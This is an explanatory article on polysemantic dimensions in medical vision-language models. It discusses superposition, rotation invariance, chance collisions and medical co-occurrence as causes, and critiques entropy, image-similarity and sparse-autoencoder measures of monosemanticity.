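# Polysemantic dimensions in medical vision-language models and why they hinder interpretation

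## What is a polysemantic dimension in a medical vision-language model?

A medical vision-language model is a neural network that learns from medical images and text, usually radiologists' reports on those images. It converts each scan into a long list of numbers, which it then uses for tasks such as scoring a diagnosis or drafting a report. Researchers who want to explain an output therefore start with these numbers. A single number often rises for several medically unrelated things, which makes it harder to interpret than if it stood for one thing a radiologist recognizes, such as a pacemaker or fluid around a lung. Researchers call such a number polysemantic, a term from linguistics for a word with more than one meaning.

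### Encoders and report writers

Research on polysemanticity in radiology concerns two kinds of model. The first is an encoder, which only turns a scan into a single list of numbers. Examples are *MedCLIP* for chest X-rays (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), *Merlin* for abdominal CT (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), and *Pillar-0*, a family of encoders for CT of the abdomen, chest and head and for breast MRI (Agrawal, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The second is a report-writing model, which also contains an image encoder but passes the encoder's output to a language model that turns it into text.

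All three encoders learned by contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, a general-purpose model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. The method needs pairs, each made up of a scan and its own report. An image encoder computes a list v for the scan, a text encoder computes a list t of the same length for the report, and the similarity of the two is their dot product after scaling both to length 1. For scan i in a batch, the loss is

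−log [ exp(vᵢ·tᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ / τ) ]

where j runs over all the reports in the batch and τ is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity count. The loss is low when the scan lies closer to its own report than to the reports of other patients, and a mirrored term does the same for each report. After training, a user can type "pleural effusion", encode the phrase and see which scans lie near it, although nobody trained a classifier for that finding.

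The three groups varied this method. Agrawal and colleagues compared up to 256 pairs at a time and kept a large language model fixed as the text encoder. Blankemeier and colleagues could fit only 18 pairs on their single graphics card. They split the reports into anatomical sections, so that on alternate steps the model compared descriptions of one region, such as 18 descriptions of the liver. They also trained the encoder to predict diagnosis codes from the patient's record. Wang and colleagues objected to treating every other patient's report as a mismatch, because two patients with the same disease may have nearly the same report. They replaced the all-or-nothing target with a graded one, based on the overlap between image and sentence on a list of 14 findings.

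The report-writing model *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) divides a chest X-ray of 518 by 518 pixels into squares of 14 pixels a side and computes a list of numbers for each square, which gives 1,369 "image tokens". A small adapter network converts these into input for a language model with 7 billion parameters. The language model processes them alongside text tokens for the reason for the examination, plus any side view, earlier X-ray and earlier report, and then generates the findings one token at a time. *RadVLM* (Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues, 2025) is tuned for conversation as well. Its roughly one million training examples pair a frontal chest X-ray with a request to draft a report, name the abnormalities, mark a finding's position or answer a series of questions.

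A model of this second kind has a separate list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer of the language model, rather than a single list for the scan. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) extracted hidden states from the middle of MAIRA-2's 32 layers and counted 3,358 tokens in an average case. Each token has 4,096 numbers, so one patient has nearly 14 million numbers at one layer.

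### Embeddings, dimensions and directions

An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image or a text. MedCLIP's and Merlin's embeddings have 512 numbers. PILLAR-0's have 1,152, according to *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues, 2026), which studied the model's chest CT version. That version takes a volume of 256 by 256 by 256 points as input, so it reduces about 17 million measurements to 1,152 numbers.

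An embedding contains too many numbers for a person to read, but few compared with the vocabulary of medicine. The health records used to train Merlin contain 16,553 distinct diagnosis codes, which Blankemeier and colleagues grouped into 1,692 broader conditions, more than three for every number in the embedding. However, they note that a code describes the patient's general health and may not correspond to anything visible in the scan. The radiologists who worked with Agrawal and colleagues also listed only 366 findings across all four types of examination, which would fit easily into 1,152 numbers. But an image also shows which side a finding is on, how severe it is, what tubes and wires the patient has and how the patient was lying, most of which a list of findings leaves out. The counts therefore make it plausible, but don't prove, that some numbers have to represent more than one thing.

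A *dimension* is one coordinate of an embedding or hidden state, such as the 897th number in PILLAR-0's embedding of each scan. Many papers call it a neuron or a channel. A *direction* is a fixed weighted combination of dimensions, which gives a scan with embedding x the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. A single dimension is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A *concept* here is something a clinician could name and check, such as a finding, an organ, a device or an imaging plane. A dimension is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated concepts and *monosemantic* if it responds to only one.

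Two concepts that share dimensions can still be separated along different directions. Suppose an embedding had only two dimensions. A pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) raises both by 1, while a pacemaker raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Each dimension responds to both concepts, and the first alone cannot distinguish an effusion from a pacemaker. However, the sum of the two dimensions is 2 for the effusion and 0 for the pacemaker, and their difference is 0 for the effusion and 2 for the pacemaker, so these two directions separate the concepts perfectly. With more concepts than dimensions, the directions would have to overlap and the separation could no longer be perfect. This is called superposition.

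Papers differ in how strictly they apply the definition. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025), which examines MedCLIP, counts a neuron as monosemantic if it is "predominantly associated with a single concept", which makes the property a matter of degree. *MedConcept* (Haque, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) describes embeddings such as Merlin's as typically "high-dimensional and poly-semantic", but assumes this without measuring it. Measuring polysemanticity takes some care because several ordinary situations look like it.

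### What polysemanticity is easily confused with

One concept can look different from image to image. On a frontal chest X-ray, a pacemaker appears as a flat rounded case below the collarbone, with wires running to the heart. On a side view, the case appears nearly edge-on. The two pixel patterns have little in common, but a dimension that responds to both is monosemantic, because a clinician would give both the same name. The best-known examples come from outside medicine. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reported a neuron in CLIP that responded to photographs of a person in a Spider-Man costume, drawings of the character and images of the written word "spider". These are mostly one concept in very different kinds of picture, but the neuron also responded to photographs of real spiders, and it is debatable whether the animal and the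 superhero count as one concept.

A concept can also spread over many dimensions. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ranked PILLAR-0's dimensions by how well each one alone separated chest CTs with a given finding from those without it, then scored scans using only the best few. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a scan with the finding scores higher than a scan without it, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over 18 findings, the AUROC was 0.752 with the single best dimension, 0.798 with the best ten, and 0.793 with all 1,152. Ten dimensions are therefore enough for a typical finding, but the others may also carry information about it. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues set a finding's ten best dimensions to zero, its AUROC fell by only 0.006 on average. They stress that other findings lost far less, which is fair evidence that the ten matter specifically to that finding. Still,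 the small drop suggests that the remaining 1,142 dimensions carried nearly everything needed.

This sort of spread is a property of a concept and polysemanticity is a property of a dimension, so either can occur without the other. If ten dimensions responded only to pleural effusion, the concept would be spread out but all ten dimensions would be monosemantic. PILLAR-0 has enough dimensions for this, since 18 findings with ten dimensions each would use only 180 of its 1,152. The lists that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues published still overlap. Dimension 897 is among the ten best for five findings: an enlarged heart, calcium in the artery walls, calcium in the coronary arteries, enlarged lymph nodes, and mosaic attenuation (a patchwork of lighter and darker lung).

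Dimension 897 looks like a plain case of polysemanticity, but it could instead respond to one concept that often occurs with another in patients. Suppose a dimension responds only to chest drains, which doctors often use to treat a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). If, hypothetically, 60 percent of scans with a pneumothorax and 5 percent of other scans showed a drain, the dimension would be active twelve times as often in pneumothorax cases, and any table of correlations would list it under both concepts. Ruling this out requires scans that show only one of the two. A pure drain dimension would be inactive on an untreated pneumothorax and active on a drain placed for some other reason.

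This explanation probably accounts for part of the list for dimension 897. Calcium in the coronary arteries and in other arteries tends to affect the same older patients, many of whom also have enlarged hearts. Enlarged lymph nodes and mosaic attenuation are harder to explain this way. Ranking dimensions cannot show whether the explanation is right, because the ranking compares all scans that have a finding with all scans that lack it, regardless of what else those patients have.

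### One concept or two: the case of heart failure

Even after a researcher has checked scans that show one finding without the other, it can be unclear whether a dimension is polysemantic. Suppose a dimension responds to both an enlarged heart and pulmonary edema. A failing heart often enlarges, and because it pumps poorly, pressure builds up in the lung vessels and fluid leaks into the lung tissue, causing edema. The dimension may therefore represent either two separate findings or the single concept of heart failure.

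Researchers have found cases very close to this one. Renzulli and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites an embedding as a few active units out of many. They had MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model, name the units from the X-rays that activated them most strongly. The 21 names that best predicted which images would activate a unit include "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" and "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema" (cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart), which belong to two different units. A third name adds congested lung vessels to the same two findings. Bouzid and colleagues found a similar unit in MAIRA-2, described as "Enlargement of cardiac silhouette often with pulmonary vascular changes", but that description predicted the unit's activity no better than guessing, so it may not describe the unit at all. Even a name that predicts well doesn't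 settle whether the unit responds to both findings, because if the strongest images happen to come from patients with heart failure, the name will mention both findings whichever of them the unit responds to.

A more careful test would compare four groups of scans: those with edema alone, an enlarged heart alone, both, and neither. A dimension that rises for edema whether or not the heart is enlarged is an edema dimension, and it is linked with heart size only because the two findings occur together. A dimension that rises only when both are present behaves much like a heart failure detector. If it rises for either one alone, heart failure is a poor name for it, because edema can also come from kidney failure or a lung injury when the heart is a normal size, and a heart can be enlarged for years without edema.

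These results describe what the dimension does, but how many concepts it responds to depends on the researcher's list of concepts. CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, has 14 labels, with separate entries for cardiomegaly and edema. Wang and colleagues tested MedCLIP on a set of CheXpert images in which each image counts as positive for only one of five findings, including these two. Under such a list, a dimension that rises only when both findings are present responds to a combination of two concepts, while under a list of diagnoses that has a separate code for heart failure, the same dimension responds to one.

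Merlin's training labels raise the same problem. Blankemeier and colleagues point out that one diagnosis code stands for a past pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries) and another for acute strain on the heart from lung disease, and that the two may look alike on a scan. They merged codes into broader conditions because of similarities like this. A dimension that responds to two merged codes counts as polysemantic under the original codes but monosemantic under the broader conditions. Whether a dimension is polysemantic therefore depends on how finely the list of concepts is divided. Hardly any dimension could be polysemantic if the only concept were "abnormal chest", while almost every dimension would be if the list had separate entries for small and large effusions on the left and on the right.

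The definition therefore depends largely on the word "unrelated", and a clinician has to judge which things are related. For some combinations the judgment is hard. Another of the names that Renzulli and colleagues obtained is "Cardiac device placement and associated pulmonary edema". This combines a device with a finding, but patients with pacemakers often have heart failure, which can cause pulmonary edema. Other combinations are easier to judge. A lung tumor, a feeding tube and the fact that the patient was lying down would not share an entry in any list of findings or diagnoses, however coarse.

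## Why does one dimension come to carry several clinical concepts?

A dimension that responds to a lung tumor, a feeding tube and a patient lying down could have arisen in several ways. The embedding may have fewer dimensions than concepts, so some concepts must share a dimension. It may have enough dimensions but represent each concept along a direction that runs across many of them. Random initialization can also lead to two concepts sharing a dimension. Researchers have demonstrated these three causes mathematically and in small artificial networks. The makeup of medical data probably worsens the problem, but this is largely an inference, because the relevant experiments used artificial data or ordinary text.

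### Superposition: more concepts than dimensions

Two dimensions can hold an effusion and a pacemaker without interference. Suppose they must also hold a third concept, a patient turned slightly to one side. If the three are equally common and equally important, the best arrangement spaces their directions evenly around a circle, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*. An effusion could then be (1, 0), a pacemaker (−0.5, 0.87) and a turned patient (−0.5, −0.87).

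The first dimension responds to all three concepts, since an effusion raises it by 1 and each of the others lowers it by 0.5. To score a scan for one concept, take the dot product of its embedding with that concept's direction and replace any negative result with zero:

| The scan shows | Embedding | Effusion score | Pacemaker score | Turned-patient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
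| Pacemaker | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Turned patient | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Effusion and pacemaker | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are perfect when a scan shows only one concept. An effusion with a pacemaker gives 0.5 in the first dimension, the same as a half-strength effusion alone. If all three concepts are present, they cancel out, and the embedding is the same as for a scan with none of them.

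The error from sharing a dimension therefore depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each appeared independently in 2 percent of scans, only about 0.1 percent of scans would show more than one, and nearly every score would be right. If each appeared in 30 percent, about 22 percent of scans would show more than one. Superposition causes little error when the concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most scans.

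The overlap between concepts also shrinks as dimensions are added. Two random directions of length 1 in MedCLIP's 512 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 (1/√512), compared with 0.5 in the triangle, and the number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The small overlaps still add up, and twenty other concepts in the same scan would typically shift the score for an absent concept by about 0.2 (√20/√512). Training doesn't choose directions at random, so these figures are only a rough guide.

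Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features x into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss was the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by the importance of each feature. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were usually present, it gave the two most important features one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged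 as a pentagon.

The ReLU was essential to this result. For a network without it, Elhage and colleagues give a loss of roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and Iᵢ its importance. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, it is never worth representing more features than there are dimensions. With one, a negative overlap costs nothing when only one feature is present, because the unwanted score becomes zero, as in the first three rows of the table.

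This makes it harder to say how far the result applies to an encoder such as MedCLIP. Scoring a scan for "pleural effusion" means taking a dot product between the image and text embeddings, and no ReLU removes the interference afterwards. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews what mathematicians have proved about reading concepts back from an embedding. If a single linear readout has to work for every combination of concepts, the number of dimensions needed grows nearly with the square of the number of concepts present at once. With methods that search for a small set of concepts to explain the embedding, it can grow roughly in proportion to the number present.

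The contrastive loss might still encourage superposition, because it is also nonlinear. A scan's slight similarity to the wrong reports adds little to the loss if its own report scores much higher. The toy networks don't show whether this leads to superposition, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A report-writing model such as MAIRA-2 is closer to their setup, since the later layers of its language model apply nonlinear functions to the hidden states.

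### No preferred axes

Rotating the embeddings can make dimensions polysemantic even when there are enough dimensions for each concept to have its own. If an encoder represents an effusion as (1, 0) and a pacemaker as (0, 1), rotating every embedding by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both dimensions then respond to both concepts, although the two concepts' directions are still perpendicular.

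The contrastive loss is exactly the same for the two versions. A rotation is a matrix R for which RᵀR = I, the matrix that leaves every list of numbers unchanged. Applying it to both an image embedding v and a text embedding t gives

(Rv)·(Rt) = vᵀRᵀRt = vᵀt = v·t

Rotating all scan and report embeddings by the same matrix R preserves their dot products. It also preserves their lengths, since the length of v is the square root of v·v. Every cosine similarity between a scan and a report is therefore unchanged, and so is the loss, which depends on the embeddings only through those similarities. The last step in a CLIP-style encoder is usually multiplication by a matrix P, so replacing P with RP in each encoder produces the rotated embeddings with no other change. For every encoder with one concept per dimension, there are infinitely many others that have the same loss but mix several concepts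 in each dimension.

Elhage and colleagues make a similar argument about word embeddings and the hidden states that pass between the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They say these representations lack a "privileged basis", meaning that nothing makes the individual dimensions special. In their view, it only makes sense to ask whether a single dimension is interpretable if the representation has a privileged basis.

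Polysemantic dimensions are therefore weak evidence of superposition. If an embedding represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some dimensions must be polysemantic, but dimensions can also be polysemantic without superposition. A forum post titled *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* complains that many researchers treat the two as the same thing. Renzulli and colleagues attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, although an arbitrary rotation could also produce them. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by defining superposition in terms of the concepts' directions, which must overlap but still let a decoder recover each concept to a stated accuracy.

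The two causes also need different remedies. Widening the embedding reduces superposition but does not correct an arbitrary rotation. Choosing better axes undoes the rotation, but it cannot give every concept its own dimension if there are more concepts than dimensions.

Some parts of a network do favor particular axes. A ReLU acts on each dimension separately, so it would turn the rotated pacemaker (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), losing half of the pattern. Lining concepts up with dimensions can avoid this damage, so training may favor that alignment in layers that end in a ReLU. Common training algorithms such as Adam may also encourage it, but more weakly. Adam sets a separate step size for each weight based on that weight's past gradients, so training depends on the axes even though the loss doesn't. Neither effect guarantees that a dimension will match a clinical concept.

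The axes of trained models don't seem wholly arbitrary. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that in general-purpose models, a few dimensions accounted for most of the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. If the axes were arbitrary, that difference would have been spread over all the dimensions. But these dimensions only separate images from text, which is no reason to expect a dimension for pleural effusion. Researchers can test an encoder by rotating its embeddings at random and measuring again how selective each dimension is. If the new dimensions are as selective as the old ones, the original axes had no special role.

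### Chance at the start of training

Even when something favors aligning concepts with individual dimensions, two concepts can end up on the same dimension by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2023) call this "incidental polysemanticity". A network starts with random weights, so some dimension happens to respond most strongly to each concept. In their networks, training strengthened that response and suppressed the weaker ones until a single dimension represented the concept. If two concepts began with the same strongest dimension, both could stay there.

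With n concepts and m dimensions, the chance that a given pair starts with the same strongest dimension is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so about n²/2m of them start with the same one. In half of these pairs, both concepts push the dimension the same way, and training moves at least one of them off it. In the other half, one concept raises the dimension and the other lowers it. The ReLU at the output prevents these two from interfering, so the overlap does not increase the loss and training leaves it in place. This predicts about n²/4m polysemantic dimensions.

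*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, tested the formula on networks trained on 256 features with between 256 and 4,096 dimensions. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic dimensions in the narrowest networks and 4 in the widest, and the results followed it closely. A few features still shared a dimension even when there were 16 dimensions for every feature.

For PILLAR-0's 1,152 dimensions and the 366 findings that radiologists listed for it, the formula gives about 29 polysemantic dimensions. The embedding would need roughly 134,000 dimensions, about the square of the number of concepts, to avoid nearly all collisions. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula's assumptions don't hold for PILLAR-0.

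The networks had a penalty that pushed every activation toward zero, which made each concept settle on one dimension. The group acknowledge that modern networks seldom use such a penalty, although they also identify noise in the neurons as a cause in a later paper. Without the penalty, they say, nothing would distinguish one axis from another, and the rotation argument would apply instead. Chance collisions are thus a more plausible explanation for a layer that ends in a ReLU than for a CLIP-style embedding.

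Each input to the networks also contained only one feature. A reader of the preliminary report predicted that if features sometimes appeared together, the number of polysemantic dimensions would fall sharply, perhaps to zero. The group replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test the prediction. The objection is stronger for hospital scans, where one image often shows several findings and devices.

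### What medical data add

Concepts in medical images are far from independent. Elhage and colleagues tested several kinds of dependence between features in their toy networks. When two features always appeared together, the network gave them perpendicular directions if it had enough room. With less room it placed them side by side, and with still less it merged them into a single direction, their sum, and no longer represented the difference between them. Features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions, because they couldn't interfere on the same input.

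If medical encoders behave in the same way, pulmonary edema and an enlarged heart could merge because they often occur together. Two unrelated concepts could also share a direction because they never occur together. Newborns may have a catheter in the umbilical vein and older adults often have calcium in the aorta, but no patient has both, so an encoder could represent them as opposite ends of one direction with almost no interference. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes "incidental" sharing, by features that rarely occur together, from "structural" sharing, by related features. A clinician would find incidental sharing more baffling because the concepts have no clinical connection.

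Experiments with text suggest that co-occurrence shapes directions in more than the simplest toy networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of the words in passages from the internet. The networks arranged the words' directions according to which words appeared together, so that the overlap between directions helped to rebuild the list. The equivalent in radiology would be a chest drain that raises the score for a pneumothorax. This would usually be right if most patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, but wrong when a doctor placed the drain to remove fluid.

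In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Gemma 2, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of some 16,000 sparse autoencoder units were active in the same stretch of text. Units that tended to be active together also had similar directions, far more than chance would produce. This is the best evidence here from a full-scale model, but the model handled only text, and the directions came from the autoencoder, which can introduce patterns of its own.

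How often two findings occur together may also matter, even if they are uncorrelated. Suppose 40 percent of patients in an intensive care unit have an effusion and 50 percent have a feeding tube, independently of each other. The two are uncorrelated, but 20 percent of scans show both. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that this frequency, not correlation, makes a unit polysemantic. If so, common findings would be at risk of sharing a unit even when they have no medical connection. But the argument concerns the units of a sparse autoencoder, and it may not hold for the dimensions of the original model.

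Medical devices are a likely source of mixed dimensions because sicker patients have more devices. The names MedGemma gave to MedCLIP units include a severe right-sided pneumothorax "with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place" and diffuse lung infiltrates with a central line. These names are consistent with MedCLIP mixing diseases with devices, but they are no more conclusive than the heart failure names.

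Broad labels can also contribute to this mixing of concepts. One of CheXpert's 14 labels, "support devices", covers tubes, lines and pacemakers. A training target based on such labels, like the graded one Wang and colleagues used for MedCLIP, does not reward an encoder for separating a pacemaker from a feeding tube.

An experiment on a toy network suggests that an encoder might not represent a very rare disease at all. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally common features in two dimensions and made one rarer. Its neighbors moved closer to it, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution left it out. Contrastive training also gives an encoder few chances to learn a rare disease. A finding present in one scan in 10,000 would appear in about one in 556 of Merlin's batches of 18 pairs, and in about one in 40 of PILLAR-0's batches of 256.

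Finally, radiologists report only part of what a scan shows. They may leave out monitoring wires, old surgical clips or the patient's rotation, particularly if nothing has changed since the last scan. Contrastive training rewards only differences that help to match a scan with its report, so separating an unreported concept from a reported one does little to lower the loss. Suppose most patients with an effusion also have monitoring wires that no report mentions. A direction that responds to both would match scans to reports almost as well as one that responds only to effusion. This follows from how the loss works, but measuring the effect would require annotations of what the reports omit.

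### Do MedCLIP's embeddings add up?

Superposition, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, assumes that a model represents a scan with two concepts by adding their directions. Renzulli and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on MedCLIP. They took 100,000 random pairs of chest X-rays from CheXpert and pasted each pair into opposite quadrants of a blank image. They then computed the embeddings of the two X-rays, vₐ and v_b, and of the combined image, vₐb, and looked for the weights that best satisfied

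wₐvₐ + w_bv_b = vₐb

Both weights averaged 0.49, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings averaged 0.97. Renzulli and colleagues take these results as support for what they call the "linear superposition hypothesis".

This result is expected if embeddings are additive, but much of it could come from how the images were built. A standard ResNet, the type of network used in this version of MedCLIP, averages its internal features over all positions in the image before it computes the embedding. Two X-rays in separate quadrants therefore contribute to that average almost independently, whatever they show. An effusion and a pacemaker in the same chest are a harder case, because the fluid can hide part of the device and one finding can change how the network processes the other.

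A component common to all embeddings could also produce these numbers. Dhimoïla and colleagues describe such components in general-purpose models, where image embeddings occupy a narrow cone and some directions act like a constant offset for every image. Suppose each MedCLIP embedding were the sum of a common part and an individual part, and the common part had x times the squared length of the individual one. Suppose also that the individual parts were all perpendicular, so that the pasted image shared with its two X-rays only what all images share. The best weights would then be x/(2x + 1) each, and the cosine similarity would be x/√((x + 1)(x + ½)). For x = 24, the weights are 0.49 and the cosine is 0.97, matching the averages that Renzulli and colleagues found.

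In that case, two unrelated chest X-rays would have a cosine similarity of 0.96. It isn't known whether MedCLIP's embeddings are that similar, but chest X-rays look much alike. The wide spread of the weights would also be consistent with this, since shifting weight from one embedding to another barely changes the total when the two are nearly parallel. Renzulli and colleagues subtracted the average embedding before they trained their sparse autoencoder, but they don't mention doing so for this test. They also don't report trying to predict the pasted image from two unrelated X-rays. If the cosine similarity stayed near 0.97 in that comparison, the test would provide little evidence about whether embeddings add up.

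Even a clean result would show only that concepts add up in the embedding, which could also happen if there were fewer concepts than dimensions and none overlapped. A more informative test would compare X-rays of the same patients before and after they received a pacemaker. If concepts add up, the embedding should change in nearly the same direction whether or not the patient also has an effusion.

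## How is polysemanticity measured, and how much has been found?

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure polysemanticity, as Filus and Pokuciński (2026) note in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. Most results come from three scores: how widely a dimension's correlations spread across disease labels, how closely the images that activate it resemble each other, and how well a written description predicts its activity. Researchers have mainly used these scores to compare a model's own dimensions with the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Most figures for the original dimensions are by-products of that comparison, and few are for medical models.

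### Entropy over disease labels

Renzulli and colleagues calculated the correlation ρᵢⱼ between each MedCLIP dimension i and each of CheXpert's 14 labels j. They converted the sizes of a dimension's correlations into shares that add up to 1, and then took the entropy of those shares:

pᵢⱼ = |ρᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |ρᵢₖ|

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Suppose a dimension has a correlation of 0.4 with pleural effusion, 0.2 with edema, −0.2 with pneumothorax and zero with the other 11 labels. The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of labels, here 2.8. Entropy ranges from 0 bits for a dimension that correlates with only one label to 3.8 bits for one that correlates equally with all 14.

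On a test set with 200 X-rays for each label, the average entropy was 2.38 for MedCLIP's dimensions and 2.25 for the SAE's units. If these figures are in bits, as the formula implies, they amount to about 5.2 and 4.8 labels, so the SAE improved on the original dimensions by less than half a label. This may slightly overstate the improvement, because Renzulli and colleagues chose this SAE from several for having the best entropy on the same test set. They also don't report how much the entropy varied between dimensions.

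The labels are correlated with one another, so an average MedCLIP dimension may respond to fewer than five concepts. A dimension that responds only to edema will also correlate with an enlarged heart, since the two often occur together. Some labels also overlap by definition, such as lung opacity, which includes both edema and consolidation.

Negative correlations between labels can also make a monosemantic dimension look polysemantic. Suppose every X-ray in the test set had exactly one of the 14 labels. A perfect pneumothorax detector would have a correlation of 1 with pneumothorax and about −0.08 with each of the other 13 labels, which are always absent when it is active. The formula ignores the sign, so these 13 small correlations together make up half of the total. The entropy is then 2.85 bits, or 7.2 labels, which is worse than the MedCLIP average even though the detector is perfectly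 monosemantic. Real CheXpert images can have several labels, so the exact figure would differ, but a score of zero may still be unattainable.

The units are also uncertain. The formula uses base-2 logarithms, but the published averages have no unit. If they use natural logarithms, 2.38 and 2.25 would correspond to 10.8 and 9.5 labels. One reason to suspect this is that 14 random correlations, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, have an average entropy of about 2.4 with natural logarithms and 3.4 in bits. If the averages use natural logarithms, MedCLIP's dimensions are about as selective among these labels as random noise. The similarity to random correlations is only circumstantial evidence for natural logarithms, because correlations with real labels are not independent.

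Dividing by the total also discards the strength of the correlations. Correlations of 0.04, 0.02 and −0.02 give the same 1.5 bits as correlations ten times larger, so a dimension that is barely related to any label can look selective.

Finally, entropy cannot detect concepts outside the label set. A dimension that responds to edema and to the patient lying down would count as an edema dimension, because CheXpert has no label for position. One that responds to pacemakers and feeding tubes would also appear monosemantic, because CheXpert labels both as "support devices".

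### Similarity of the activating images

A score that needs no labels comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, who worked with ordinary photographs. Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) is high if the images that strongly activate a dimension resemble one another. To compute it, they run a large set of images through the model and rescale the dimension's values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A separate image encoder then judges how similar each pair of images is. If aₙ is the rescaled value for image n and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between images n and m, the score is

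MS = Σₙ<ₘ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σₙ<ₘ aₙaₘ

The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with the most weight on pairs in which both images strongly activate the dimension. Suppose two X-rays of pacemakers each have an activation of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and an X-ray of an effusion has an activation of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The three pairs have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5. If the effusion X-ray had not activated the dimension, the score would be 0.9.

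Pach and colleagues used the image encoder DINOv2 to compute the score for five layers of a large CLIP model. The best original dimension in each layer scored only 0.01. The best SAE unit scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE, even when the SAE had no more units than the layer had dimensions. With 64 times as many units, the best score was 1.00.

Average scores were lower than the best unit's. In the final layer, the average was 0.0135 for the original dimensions and between 0.12 and 0.23 for SAE units, according to the appendix of the group's 2025 preprint. Most SAE units therefore improved on the original dimensions but remained far from the ideal.

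To test whether people agree with the score, Pach and colleagues showed participants the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two neurons and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. They asked 1,000 such questions, with three answers to each, and the majority answer matched the score 82.8 percent of the time. Agreement was only 56.6 percent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but reached 100 percent when they differed by more than 0.8. The score is therefore a poor way to rank neurons with similar scores, although it works well for finding large differences.

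The very low scores for original dimensions are less informative than they look, because an original dimension usually has an intermediate value for every image, whereas an SAE unit is zero for most of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 X-rays show a pacemaker and have a rescaled value of 1, while the other 990 have a value of 0.5. The ten images with the highest values all show a pacemaker, but pairs of these images make up only about 0.04 percent of the total weight, so the score would be close to the average similarity between any two X-rays. If the other 990 had a value of zero, as they might for an SAE unit, only the pacemaker pairs would count.

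The published figures fit this explanation. The original dimensions in CLIP's final layer had nearly identical scores, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. Their average score rose from 0.0135 to 0.48 when a CLIP model was used instead of DINOv2 to measure image similarity. Filus and Pokuciński found that a similar CLIP model gives two images an average similarity of 0.52, so 0.48 is roughly the score expected if the dimension's activity hardly affected the weighting. The low scores show that the dimensions are not sparse, but they don't establish how many concepts each one represents.

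The model used to judge image similarity affects the scores of SAE units too. Filus and Pokuciński compared three such judges and found that average similarity was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3. MS was also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3, whichever model the SAE came from. They also found a unit that scored about 0.3 even though its strongest images mixed animals, textures, boats and food. Another unit scored lower despite mixing only islands and musical instruments.

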